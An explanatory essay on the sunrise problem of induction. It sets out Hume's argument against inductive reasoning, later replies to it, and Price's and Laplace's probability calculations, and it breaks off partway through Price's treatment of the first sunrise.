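# The sunrise argument: Hume, Laplace, and whether regularities can be made necessary

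## The sunrise example and the terms needed to discuss it

The sunrise argument is a standard example in the philosophy of induction, which studies how experience of some cases can support beliefs about others. The sun has risen on every recorded day, and almost nobody doubts that it will rise tomorrow. The question is what reason the past sunrises give us to expect another. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that no reasoning leads from the past sunrises to that expectation. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who wrote on mathematics, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the sunrise as a problem in probability and calculated odds for it.

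An obvious reply is that we know why the sun rises: the Earth turns, and nothing is on its way to stop it. But this reply relies on the laws of motion, and our ground for trusting those laws tomorrow is that they have held so far. They have held in far more cases than the sunrise has, admittedly. Still, the same question comes up again, and it comes up for any regularity at all, which is why so homely an example has lasted. (It assumes an observer at an ordinary latitude. In the high Arctic the sun stays down for weeks each winter.)

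### Three questions in one example

People who discuss the sunrise often confuse three questions: whether the sun will rise tomorrow, whether it will rise every day from now on, and whether it *must* rise. If the sun must rise every day, then it will rise every day, and if it will rise every day, then it will rise tomorrow. Neither step works in reverse. Astronomers expect the sun to run out of fuel in some billions of years, so the claim about every future day is almost certainly false, but that doesn't make tomorrow's sunrise any less likely.

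A regularity can also hold without exception and still be an accident. Suppose someone tosses a new coin four times, gets heads each time, and then melts it down. Every toss in that coin's history landed heads, but any of them could have landed tails.

Evidence bears differently on these claims. A universal generalization is a claim that covers every case, observed or not. One example, "the sun rises every day", can never be more probable than "the sun will rise tomorrow", because tomorrow is one of the days. A failure tomorrow would refute both claims, while a failure next year would refute only the general one. The size of the gap between the two probabilities is disputed, and on some assumptions it is enormous. The claim that the sun must rise adds that it could not fail to rise. Two people could agree about every sunrise there will ever be and still disagree about whether any of them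 could have failed to happen, and watching more sunrises would not settle their disagreement.

### Induction, deduction and justification

In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stock example: all human beings are mortal; Madonna is a human being; therefore Madonna is mortal. Accepting the premises while denying the conclusion would be a contradiction. But the conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises, at least implicitly.

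In *The Problem of Induction*, Leah Henderson defines inductive inference as inference from the observed to the unobserved, or to general laws. Her example, from Hume, is that bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so the next loaf that looks like that will too. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, since the next loaf might be poisonous. The unobserved cases don't have to be in the future. A geologist who works out how a valley formed is reasoning from processes that people have watched to one that nobody saw.

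The definition covers two different conclusions. Someone who has seen many ravens, all black, may infer that the next raven will be black or that all ravens are. The Victorian logician John Venn thought that inferring the general claim first, and then the next raven's color from it, was merely a convenience, though one so great that we cannot avoid it in practice. In the sunrise case, the choice between the two inferences matters more than Venn's remark suggests, because the general claim is riskier and someone might have good grounds for predicting the next sunrise without having good grounds for the general law.

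Any objection to inductive arguments has to be that their premises give no support at all to their conclusions, since deductive invalidity is not a fault in them. Assessing this objection requires distinguishing between explaining an inference and justifying it. Explaining an inference means describing what causes people to make it, while justifying it means giving a reason to think that conclusions reached in that way are true, or at least likely to be. For example, a gambler who has watched the roulette ball land on black eight times may feel sure that red is due. Psychologists can explain the feeling, but their explanation does not make red more likely.

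Bertrand Russell insisted on this distinction in 1912. He argued that repetition causes people and animals to expect more of the same, but that whether the expectation has any reasonable ground is a separate question. A chicken expects food when it sees the farmer who has fed it every day, and expects it just as confidently on the day he comes to wring its neck. Karl Popper later separated a psychological problem of induction (why do reasonable people have such expectations?) from a logical one (are they justified in having them?). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he illustrated the difference with a case borrowed from Russell, in which a person's mental habits do not follow the rules of inductive inference. If the only support for those rules is that human minds work that way, we can call this person unusual, but we have no grounds for calling the person irrational.

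Hume offered an explanation, which he called custom or habit. After seeing flame and heat together many times, the mind passes from one to the other without any reasoning. According to Henderson, Hume's readers still disagree about whether he also concluded that the resulting beliefs are unjustified, and some think he was only describing how the mind forms them.

Justification in this sense does not require certainty. A European in 1600 who had seen thousands of swans, all white, had good reason to expect the next one to be white. The black swans of Australia show that the conclusion that all swans are white was false, but not that it was foolish to draw it from that evidence.

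### Probability as a degree of belief

Since certainty is out of reach, several replies to Hume aim at probability. Hume's own "probable reasoning" is any reasoning from experience about matters of fact, and it need not involve a number. In the mathematical replies, probability is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly a person with given information should believe something. The number can change when the information changes, even if the thing the belief is about stays the same.

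Suppose a box holds two coins, an ordinary one and one with a head on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking. She has no reason to favour either, so she gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that she is holding the two-headed coin. This is her prior probability, the one she holds before the evidence comes in. She tosses the coin and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to do that, while the ordinary coin had one chance in two. To take the toss into account she multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the result, and then divides by the total:

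(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

So her posterior probability, the one she holds after seeing the evidence, is 2/3. If she tosses again, 2/3 becomes the new prior, and a second head raises her probability to 4/5. This procedure applies Bayes's theorem, named after the English minister Thomas Bayes.

| Heads in a row | Probability that the coin is two-headed | Probability that the next toss lands heads |
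|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | 2049/2050 |

The right-hand column is always higher than the middle one because an ordinary coin may land heads next time too. The middle column is in effect the probability that the coin will never land tails, however long she goes on tossing, since an ordinary coin is almost certain to land tails eventually. The difference between the columns is a small example of the gap between predicting the next event and asserting a law. The coins also illustrate the question about "must", since the two-headed coin lands heads because of how it is made, while an ordinary coin that lands heads ten times running does so by luck.

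Two features of the calculation matter for the sunrise. First, the answer depends on the prior. If the box had held 999 ordinary coins and one two-headed coin, the probability that she held the two-headed coin after ten heads in a row would be only about 0.51. Second, a prior of zero stays at zero, so if she had ruled out a two-headed coin from the start, no run of heads, however long, could bring her to believe in one.

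In the coin story, she also knows what kinds of coin were in the box, how many there were of each, and that she picked one blindly. No one has this sort of information about the regularities of nature, so anyone calculating the odds of a sunrise has to assume something in its place.

### Regularities that seem necessary

Hume wrote in *Of the probability of chances*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise "only probable" would appear ridiculous, even though experience is our only assurance of it. To fit ordinary speech, he proposed dividing human reason into knowledge, which comes from comparing ideas, as in arithmetic; proofs, which come from cause and effect and leave no doubt; and probabilities, which leave some. On this scheme, we have a proof that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is an odd sort of proof by modern standards, since it rests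 only on past cases yet is entirely free from doubt.

A regularity like this is necessary-seeming, meaning that it has held so constantly that its failure looks impossible. This describes how the regularity appears to observers, and Hume thought the appearance misleads them. He wrote that we imagine we could have known, if we had suddenly come into the world, that one billiard ball would set another moving, without waiting to see it happen. On his account, custom is hardest to notice where it is strongest. John Stuart Mill made much the same point a century later against William Whewell, who had claimed that we cannot even imagine an exception to the principle that every event has a cause. Mill answered that associations come to seem necessary once they are entrenched.

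Whether the sunrise is necessary depends on the kind of necessity meant. A statement is logically necessary if denying it is contradictory, as with "either it will rain or it will not". It is necessary by definition if the meanings of its words make it true, as with "bachelors are unmarried". A regularity is necessary in nature if the things involved could not behave otherwise, given what they are or what laws govern them, even though one can describe them doing so without contradiction.

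No party to the debate holds that the sunrise is logically necessary. Hume wrote in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* that it is "no less intelligible a proposition" that the sun will not rise tomorrow than that it will, and that it implies no more contradiction. He also argued, more strongly, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* that forming a clear idea of a thing is enough to show that it is possible, so a change in the course of nature is possible too. Those who believe in necessity in nature accept that we can imagine the sun failing to rise, but deny that this shows it could happen.

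### A short chronology

Doubts about induction are older than Hume. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus objected that reviewing only some cases leaves the general conclusion insecure and that reviewing all of them is impossible. Hume published his own argument in the *Treatise* in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748, in the book now called *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, which contains the remark about the sun not rising.

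In 1763 Price published an essay on probability that Bayes had left unfinished at his death, and added an appendix applying its results to the return of the sun. Price wrote roughly half of the text, including all the numerical examples (Stigler 2018, *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*). Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, infers from new evidence about the title Price gave the essay that Price almost surely took up the work as a defence against Hume on whether testimony can make a miracle credible, and that Bayes may well have done so too. Price did not openly name Hume as his target until 1767. This motive is inferred largely from a title and is open to dispute, but if the inference is right, the first person to put odds on the sunrise did so while arguing against Hume.

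Laplace gave a general rule for such cases in a 1774 memoir. He applied it to the sunrise in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), a book for general readers that he says grew out of a lecture in Paris in 1795. Venn later named Laplace's rule the "rule of succession" and found it hard to take seriously. In 1918 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad showed that such calculations, however well they predict the next case, give very little support to an exceptionless law unless observers have already examined a large share of all cases.

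The idea that Hume left philosophy with a "problem of induction" also dates mainly from the twentieth century. Hume rarely used the word "induction", and few readers before then thought he had raised a special difficulty about it. Broad did much to establish the modern view in a 1926 lecture, where he called the missing justification for induction a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. From the 1990s, Brian Ellis and other philosophers known as scientific essentialists revived a much older idea, that things behave as they do because of the kinds of things they are.

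These writers give three answers to the question of why the sun should rise tomorrow. Hume says that past sunrises have given us a habit of expecting the next one, and that no argument can get from the past cases to the next without assuming the point in question. Price and Laplace say that a person who starts out ignorant and counts sunrises can calculate the probability of another, which is very high but always short of certainty. Others say that the regularity is no accident, because it follows from the meanings of our words or from the essential nature of the things involved.

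## Hume: no argument leads from past sunrises to the next one

Hume came to induction by way of cause and effect. He thought that whenever we believe something we neither see nor remember, we infer it through a causal connection. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, and another man finds a watch on a desert island and concludes that people have been there. Hume argued that we learn what causes what only from experience. Adam, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience of the world, could have seen that water is clear and runs freely without being able to tell that he would drown in it. An effect is a separate event from its cause, so studying the cause will not reveal it.

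But experience covers only what has already happened, and we use it to form beliefs about what hasn't. Hume wanted to know what reasoning, if any, takes us from past experience to those beliefs.

### Bread

We can perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but not the quality that makes it nourish us. Hume calls this quality a "secret power", and we suppose that a new loaf has it because the loaf looks and feels like the ones we have eaten. Strictly, though, we have learned from past meals only that those loaves nourished us at those times. When we expect the next loaf to nourish us, we assume that things with similar perceptible qualities also have similar secret powers.

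Chemists have since found out why bread nourishes, but their explanation comes from observation and is open to the same question as the laws of motion behind the sunrise.

The sunrise has the same structure. The claim that tonight will end in a sunrise goes beyond the observation that every night so far has. Hume is willing to allow that we may justly infer the claim from the observation, and he knows that everyone does, but he asks anyone who thinks a chain of reasoning connects the two to produce it.

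### The argument in steps

Hume was not content to wait for someone to produce the reasoning. He argued that there could not be any, at length in the *Treatise* (book 1, part 3, section 6) and more briefly in section 4 of the *Enquiry*. Henderson sets the argument out as a list of premises and conclusions. Adapted to the sunrise, it goes like this:

1. To reason from past sunrises to the next one, we need the uniformity principle, which is the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
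2. All reasoning is either demonstrative or probable.
3. Demonstrative reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. We can conceive of a change in the course of nature, so such a change is possible, and there is no contradiction in supposing it.
5. So no demonstrative reasoning establishes the uniformity principle.
6. All probable reasoning presupposes the uniformity principle.
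7. An argument cannot support a principle that it presupposes.
8. So no probable reasoning establishes the uniformity principle.
9. So no reasoning establishes it, and none leads from past sunrises to the next.

Hume says little in defence of the first premise. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* fill this gap by explaining that reason's only evidence is the memory of past experience. We don't remember tomorrow's sunrise, so we need a further premise to connect it with what we do remember.

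The second premise depends on how "demonstrative" and "probable" are defined. If "demonstrative" just meant "deductively valid", the third premise would be false. For example, it is valid to argue that whatever has happened every morning so far will happen tomorrow, that the sun has risen every morning so far, and that it will therefore rise tomorrow, yet the conclusion can be denied without contradiction. Henderson therefore defines demonstrative reasoning as reasoning that makes no appeal to observation, and probable reasoning as reasoning that does, so all reasoning is one or the other.

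Hume illustrates the fourth premise with the sunrise. Because "the sun will not rise to-morrow" makes sense, he says, we would try "in vain" to "demonstrate its falsehood." By contrast, nobody who understands the numbers can coherently think that three times five is not half of thirty. Hume also asks us to imagine something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. It would be astonishing, but the description makes sense.

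Hume thinks that probable reasoning for the uniformity principle goes in a circle. He can accept that each past day, when it came, resembled the days before it, and that the principle has therefore passed many thousands of tests. But to conclude from this record that it will pass the next one, we have to assume that the next test will resemble the earlier ones.

Hume also considers an opponent who attributes the regularity to a power that produces it. The opponent says that bread could not have nourished people without such a power, and that the power guarantees it will nourish them again. Hume grants the power for the sake of argument, but past meals then show only that those loaves had it when people ate them. If the opponent replies that things which look alike have always had like powers, he is again describing the past, and Hume can repeat his question each time he gives this answer.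 In the *Enquiry*, Hume adds that the secret nature of things might change without any change in how they look.

Hume also argues from the number of cases. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, he writes that reason draws the same conclusions from one circle as it would from surveying every circle in the universe. But when we learn from experience, we trust a long run far more than a single case. Eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody concludes from this that they will all taste the same. Hume concludes that reason cannot be what makes us surer after a thousand sunrises than after one.

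Hume was too quick here, because growing confidence with repetition does not show that reason is absent. The woman with the unknown coin in the previous section used arithmetic to go from 2/3 after one head to 1024/1025 after ten, although each head was just like the one before. Her confidence grew because an ordinary coin is much less likely to land heads ten times in a row than once. Hume could fairly answer that she knew from experience what was in the box, but that answer relies on his charge of circularity.

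### Custom, and the source of "must"

If reasoning does not produce our expectations, something else must. Hume imagines a person with excellent reasoning who arrives suddenly in the world. At first she sees one event after another and can infer nothing. After seeing similar things regularly occur together, she expects one whenever the other appears. She still has no idea what power links them, and she would keep expecting it even if someone convinced her that her understanding had played no part.

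The principle at work is custom, or habit. Hume says that this word only points to a feature of human nature that everyone recognises, and that he may be unable to find its cause. In *Of the probability of causes*, he says that the habit grows by degrees as each new instance adds force to it. It also needs something present to set it off, such as the grey light before dawn. The mind then passes to the thought of the sun coming up, which has a steadiness that mere fancies lack, such as a sunless morning we picture at will. This steadiness is all that Hume means by belief.

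Hume called this habit "the great guide of human life", without which we could never fit means to ends. He thought nature was wise to entrust something so necessary to instinct, because reason is slow, often mistaken, and missing in early infancy. A child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles, and no one supposes that the child has worked through an argument about the uniformity of nature. This is good evidence about what moves the child but weaker evidence that no argument exists, since people can do something before anyone can explain it, as they breathed long before anyone understood oxygen.

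Hume also uses custom to explain the idea of necessity. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, he starts from his general principle that every idea is a copy of some impression, meaning something we have sensed or felt, and looks for the impression behind the word "must". When one billiard ball strikes another, we see them touch and we see the second move after the first, but we see nothing that ties the two events together. Watching more collisions shows us nothing new. Repetition doesn't change the balls either, since a collision today does not depend on one that happened a year ago. It changes the observer, who now feels her thought carried from the first event to the second.

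That feeling is the impression Hume was looking for. He concludes that necessity "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects", and that we ascribe it to objects because the mind tends to spread its own feelings over the things that prompt them. On this account, someone who says that the sun *must* rise has correctly noticed that she cannot help expecting it, but has mistaken this for a fact about the sun.

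Hume suggested that the necessary connection between cause and effect might depend on our inference from one to the other. He expected readers to find this ridiculous and to object that causes would go on working if there were no minds. He agreed that the regular sequences would continue without us, and that objects may have qualities we know nothing of. He denied only that we have any clear idea of a necessity located in objects. That denial depends on his principle that ideas copy impressions, which many philosophers reject. If we can form the idea of something by describing what it would do, as physicists did with atoms long before anyone had an image of one, then necessity in nature could be a hypothesis about the world. Necessitarians, who believe in real necessary connections, hold that our inference depends on the connection.

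### Why the sunrise is a "proof"

None of this made Hume doubt that the sun would rise tomorrow. His remark that it would be ridiculous to call the sunrise "only probable" was aimed at John Locke, the English philosopher of the previous century, whom he names in *Of Probability*. Locke had divided all arguments into demonstrative and probable, so the sunrise, like the mortality of all human beings, had to count as probable. In ordinary speech, that sounds like an admission of doubt. Hume therefore added a third class of arguments.

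| Kind of evidence | Source | Is any doubt left? | Hume's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (the *Treatise* calls it "knowledge") | Comparing ideas | No | Three times five is half of thirty |
| Proof | Experience without exceptions | No | The sun will rise tomorrow; fire burns |
| Probability | Experience with exceptions, or equal chances as with dice | Yes | Rhubarb will act as a purge; there will be frost in January |

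Hume thus uses "probable" in two senses. In the numbered argument it has Locke's wide sense, which includes proofs. The argument therefore applies to the sunrise even if we call it a proof, and our expectation of it rests on custom just as much as our expectation of frost does. The two expectations differ because the customs formed differently. When past outcomes have varied, we expect each in proportion to how often it has occurred, but when the past has been uniform, we expect the same event with complete assurance.

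Hume is describing a feeling here. As a rule for setting odds, his description would be reckless, because it would justify firm confidence in heads after four heads in four tosses. Hume says that firm reliance comes only after a long course of uniform experience, but he doesn't say how long. Price and Laplace gave a definite answer, in which confidence rises with each success but never reaches certainty.

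One could reply to Hume that the next sunrise is at least likely, even if no argument makes it certain. Hume considers this reply for dice in *Of the probability of chances*. Suppose that four faces of a die carry one figure and two carry another. He argues that calling the first figure more likely only means that more faces carry it, which is true by counting but doesn't explain why the count should make us expect anything. This objection is effective if likelihood is defined as a number of equal chances. It is less effective if a probability measures how strongly to believe something, but one must still explain why the count should determine how strongly we believe, and why days should be treated like faces of a die.

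### Was Hume a sceptic about induction?

The nine steps end with the claim that no reasoning leads from past sunrises to the next. Henderson's version also concludes that the expectation of another sunrise is not justified. That conclusion requires the extra premise that an inference is justified only if some chain of reasoning connects its premises to its conclusion. Scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted that premise.

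Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as doing what we would now call cognitive psychology. On their reading, he shows which faculty of the mind produces our expectations, not that those expectations are unjustified. Much in the text supports this. Hume asks whether reason or the imagination moves us from cause to effect. He writes that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he says that he asks his question out of curiosity, adding "I will not say scepticism". In the *Treatise* he also lays down rules for judging causes well, which would be odd if he thought all such judgments equally groundless.

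Others, including Tom Beauchamp, Alexander Rosenberg and Annette Baier, think Hume was attacking only the rationalists of his time, who hoped to demonstrate truths about nature by pure reason. But Henderson points out that half of Hume's argument is about probable reasoning, which Hume would not have needed to discuss if the rationalists were his only opponents.

The usual, sceptical reading also has support. Hume writes that we can never satisfy ourselves by reason why we should extend experience beyond the cases we have observed, and he put the word "sceptical" in the titles of the two central sections of the *Enquiry*. He also says that as an agent he is quite satisfied, but as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation of the inference. The psychological reading seems the better account of what he set out to show, but it does not remove the problem. Anyone who thinks that past sunrises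 justify expecting another must either find the argument that Hume could not find or explain how an expectation can be justified without one.

### From conceivable to possible

The fourth premise relies on Hume's rule that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. Yet people have often seemed to conceive of things that turned out to be impossible. For some two thousand years, geometers imagined that they could divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that it cannot be done. Hume could reply that their idea only seemed clear, but then we need a test for whether an idea is clear, and his argument works only if the idea of a sunless morning passes it.

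Essentialists raise a different objection. If some things behave as they do because of their nature, and we can discover that nature only by observation, then we could coherently imagine them behaving otherwise because we didn't know their nature, even though they couldn't behave that way.

If this is right, the step from "conceivable" to "possible" fails, but this damages Hume's argument less than one might expect. He needs the step to show that reason alone cannot establish the uniformity of nature, and anyone who says that we discover the natures of things by observation already agrees with that. So Hume could drop the claim that a change in nature is possible and say only that nobody can rule one out without consulting experience. The essentialist would then have to explain how experience rules it out, and would face the other half of the dilemma.

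Immanuel Kant attacked another of Hume's premises, that reason without experience establishes only what we cannot deny without contradiction. He argued that we need some concepts, including causation, to have any experience at all, so we can know certain substantial truths about the world in advance. Even if he was right, knowing that every event has some cause is not enough to know that the sun will rise tomorrow.

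### Is the circle vicious?

The most natural defence of induction is that it works, but Hume replies that this assumes what it should prove. Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, think this reply confuses two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, and nobody defends such arguments. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the rule itself is reliable. An example is "Most inductive inferences have succeeded so far, so most inductive inferences succeed." The premise is only about past inferences, and the argument uses induction only in the step from premise to conclusion.

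Van Cleve holds that if a rule is in fact reliable, a person who applies it to justified premises gets a justified conclusion, whether or not she can show that the rule is reliable. Deduction seems to need a similar allowance, since no argument can persuade someone who refuses to infer anything. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts *p*, and accepts that *p* implies *q*, but will not conclude *q*. Achilles adds premises stating that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts each one but still will not conclude *q*.

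Bad rules can also be defended by their own standards. A counterinductivist expects whatever has happened so far to stop happening. Every evening he predicts that the sun will not rise the next day, and he is always wrong. When his friends point this out, he answers that his method has always failed, so by his own rule it should now succeed. Like the inductivist who cites induction's past success, he is using his rule to justify itself.

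Papineau grants this and says that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It checks whether our beliefs about induction fit together. An inductivist could fail this check, because if most of her predictions had been wrong, her own rule would lead her to conclude that it was a poor one. But the argument cannot give a reason to someone who already doubts the rule. If Hume was asking for such a reason, as he seems to have been, his argument still holds. If a rule needs only to be reliable to be justified, then induction may be justified, but we would have no independent way of finding out whether it is.

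Another reply is that there is no circle because there is no single uniformity principle. The future resembles the past in some ways and not in others. A person of thirty-nine has been under forty on every birthday so far but should not expect the same of the next one. Nelson Goodman made a related point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to anything that is either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined afterwards. We cannot choose between them just by expecting more of the same.

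Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton have concluded that each inductive inference relies on its own factual assumption. The prediction of a sunrise might rest on the assumption that the Earth's rotation is stable, which rests on others in turn, so the justification forms a chain instead of Hume's circle. Sober thinks the chain leaves the sceptical conclusion much as it was, while Norton thinks it ends harmlessly. The chain better describes how an astronomer would defend the sunrise prediction, but each link is still a claim about unobserved cases supported by observed ones.

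### Does Hume demand that induction be deduction?

Hume's argument has two halves. The first shows that no demonstration makes the next sunrise certain. In the second, Hume objects that probable reasoning is circular, an objection that applies even if we conclude only that the sun will probably rise. Critics often say that Hume faults induction for failing to be deduction. P. F. Strawson, for example, held that conforming to inductive standards is simply part of what "reasonable" means. The charge would be fair if Hume had stopped after the first half, but it doesn't apply to the second.

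The critics are right, though, that the first half of Hume's argument has a gap. Hume shows that no demonstration can establish that the sun will rise, but he doesn't rule out a demonstration that it will *probably* rise, given the record so far. That claim about probability could be a mathematical truth, which no one could deny without contradiction even if the sun then failed to rise. Hume's remarks about dice show that he had thought about likelihood, but not that he had seen this possibility.

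### Which premise each reply denies

| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Kant | That reason without experience establishes only what we cannot deny without contradiction |
| Scientific essentialism | That whatever we can clearly conceive is possible |
| Price, Laplace and their successors | That reasoning beyond experience must presuppose uniformity, or that we need more than a high probability |
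| Van Cleve and Papineau | That an argument cannot support the rule it uses |
| Sober, Okasha and Norton | That all inductive inferences share one uniformity principle |
| Strawson | That inductive standards need an argument behind them |

The probabilists appear with two denials because they disagree with each other. Some hold that the calculation starts from ignorance and assumes nothing about nature. Others, more modestly, admit an assumption and claim only to show what follows from it. Bassford's *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction* (2022) examines one version of essentialism, associated with Howard Sankey and Marc Lange, who answer the sceptic by appealing to natural kinds, which are classes that exist in nature independently of how we sort things. Popper accepted Hume's argument and denied that science relies on induction.

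Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, also accepted the argument in 1938, but defended induction as the best bet available. If observed frequencies settle down to a stable value in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the frequency seen so far will eventually get close to that value, and if they don't settle, no method will find a stable value. One objection is that an oracle might predict correctly even in a disorderly world. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the oracle's record and follow it, though Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, remarks that he never showed how. The defence also concerns only the long run, and many other rules converge on the same value but give different predictions for tomorrow.

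Gerhard Schurz has tried to supply the missing proof with meta-induction, a strategy that weights the predictions of all available methods by their past success. In the long run, this strategy provably does as well as the best of those methods. Since ordinary induction has the best record so far, Schurz concludes that we should follow it. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, challenged the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction, and Schurz replied in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) that her objection relies on a stronger condition than he needs. Bakshi raises a difficulty that the sunrise illustrates. A method that has agreed with induction every day until now, but predicts darkness for tomorrow, has exactly the same record as induction.

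## Price and Laplace: the chance of the next sunrise can be calculated

Hume argued that no one could demonstrate that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he did not rule out demonstrating how probable it is. That requires a way to calculate a probability from a record of past events. Thomas Bayes had found one by the time he died in 1761, but he never published it.

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes asks how likely it is that an event's chance of happening on a single trial lies between any two given limits, when we know only how often the event has happened and how often it has failed. "Chance" here means a fixed tendency, like the bias of a coin. Mathematicians could already deal with the reverse problem. Abraham De Moivre, for example, had shown how to start from a known chance, such as that of throwing a six with a fair die, and calculate how far the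 results of many trials are likely to stray from it. Bayes's method suits a gambler who has seen only the throws, and we are in the same position with nature.

Price found the essay among Bayes's papers and sent it to the Royal Society with a covering letter. He wrote that everyone knows more experiments give us more reason to trust a conclusion, but nobody could say how much more. He thought people knew little about inductive reasoning except that it sometimes convinces us and sometimes doesn't. Price also had a religious interest in the problem. De Moivre had argued that fixed laws in nature point to an intelligent cause, and Price thought Bayes's result served this argument better because it measures our reason for thinking that a recurring order comes from stable causes rather than luck.

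### How early Bayes had the result

In 1749 the philosopher David Hartley wrote in a book that an "ingenious Friend" had sent him a solution to the inverse problem. Hartley described an event that had happened *p* times and failed *q* times, as Bayes also did. Much later, Andrew Dale found a proof of one of the essay's rules in a notebook Bayes kept. The undated entry falls between one from July 1746 and one from the last day of 1749.

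In *The Rule of Succession* (1989), Zabell thinks this makes it almost certain that the friend was Bayes. Stephen Stigler had proposed Nicholas Saunderson, a Cambridge professor of mathematics. Zabell objects that Saunderson had been dead for ten years when Hartley's book came out, and that there is no sign he ever wrote on probability. Stigler himself wrote in 2018 that there is evidence Bayes told Hartley about the work.

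The date matters because Hume's *Enquiry* appeared in 1748, and Zabell suggests that Bayes may have answered it within a year. The notebook is consistent with that, but also with Bayes having started in 1746 or 1747, before the *Enquiry* appeared. Bayes's essay never mentions Hume, and most of his notes have not survived. Stigler also connects Bayes with Hume's book, but thinks that its chapter on miracles provoked him, and calls this the most speculative step in his account.

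### What Price wanted it for

The Royal Society printed the essay under an uninformative title, but in 1764 Price had fifty separate copies made under a new one, which promised a way to calculate "the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". Stigler argues that Price must have chosen this title, because he would have paid for the printing, and adds that even a charitable reading of the paper does not support so sweeping a claim.

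Price used the same wording in a 1767 book in which he openly attacked Hume on miracles. Hume had argued that a miracle would break a law of nature, that unvarying experience supports such laws, and that a false report is therefore always more likely than a miracle. Price replied that unvarying experience leaves more room for exceptions than Hume supposed, taking his figures from the appendix he had added to Bayes's essay. Hume wrote to him that this way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but that he needed time to weigh it. According to Stigler, Hume apparently never felt any need to retract his argument.

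This use of the figures explains why Price works as hard in the appendix to show that a long record leaves room for a failure as he does to show that it supports a prediction.

### Bayes's table

Bayes imagined a level square table and a ball that is equally likely to stop anywhere on it. Someone throws the ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to the left-hand edge. He then throws another ball many times and counts a success whenever it stops between that edge and the line. The farther the line is from the edge, the more likely each throw is to succeed. A person who hears only the count of successes and failures has to work out where the line probably is.

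The first throw makes every position of the line equally likely. This gives a uniform prior, meaning that before any results come in, every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely. To apply the table to the sunrise, we have to assume the same about the sun's chance of returning, because we know nothing that favours one value over another (the principle of indifference). Price reports that Bayes first took this as his rule but then doubted whether everyone would find it reasonable. Bayes therefore stated his result for the table, where nobody could dispute it, and put his reasons for extending it to unknown events in a separate note.

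Suppose that the ball goes down *n* times and every throw is a success. All *n* throws have then stopped to the left of the line, so, counting the throw that fixed the line, the line marks the farthest right that any of *n* + 1 throws has gone. For the farthest of them to be in the left half of the table, all *n* + 1 must have stopped in the left half, and the probability of that is (1/2)^(*n*+1). Which of the throws went farthest makes no difference. So the probability that the line lies in the right half, which is the probability that the chance of success is more than one half, is

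1 − (1/2)^(*n*+1).

Expressed as odds, this is 2^(*n*+1) − 1 to 1.

### One return of the sun

Price asks us to imagine a person who has just come into the world and has to learn from observation how it works. The sun would probably catch his attention first. When it set, he would have no idea whether he would ever see it again. If it came back once, Price says, he could expect another return, with odds of 3 to 1 "for some probability of this".

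Price explains the phrase "some probability" earlier in the appendix to Bayes's essay, where he says that one success gives odds of 3 to 1 for "somewhat more than an even chance" of another. He is using the formula above, which gives 2² − 1 = 3 when *n* = 1. After two returns the odds are 7 to 1, and after three they are 15 to 1.

Price then supposes that the newcomer has seen the sun return a million times, and he puts the odds at the millionth power of 2 to one. The formula gives 2^1,000,001 − 1 to 1, which is almost exactly twice as much. Zabell attributes the difference to Price leaving out the "− 1" and using the number of returns as the exponent instead of the number of risings, which is one more. Price's general rule, a few pages earlier, is correct. The error hardly matters when the odds are more than 300,000 digits long, but after one return the same shortcut would give 2 to 1 instead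 of 3 to 1.

These are the odds that the sun's chance of coming back is better than even, not the odds that it will come back. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 51 times in 100 can be certain that heads is more likely than tails, but should give only 0.51 to heads on the next toss. In the same way, the newcomer could be almost certain that the sun is more likely than not to return without being almost certain that it will. How sure he should be of the return depends on how far above one half the chance is.

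### Why the first sunrise doesn't count

After the newcomer has seen the sun twice, Price counts only one success. He deliberately leaves out the first sighting and uses the example of a die to explain why.

Suppose we know nothing about a die, not even how many sides it has. Before the first throw, any particular side we name is extremely unlikely to come up, because there could be any number of others. The first throw shows that the die has the side that came up, but gives no reason to think that side will come up often. Only after that throw can we ask what the chance of that side is and reasonably treat every answer as equally likely, so the calculation begins with the second throw. Likewise, a person who had never seen a sun could not have wondered about its chance of appearing, so ten sunrises count as nine successes.

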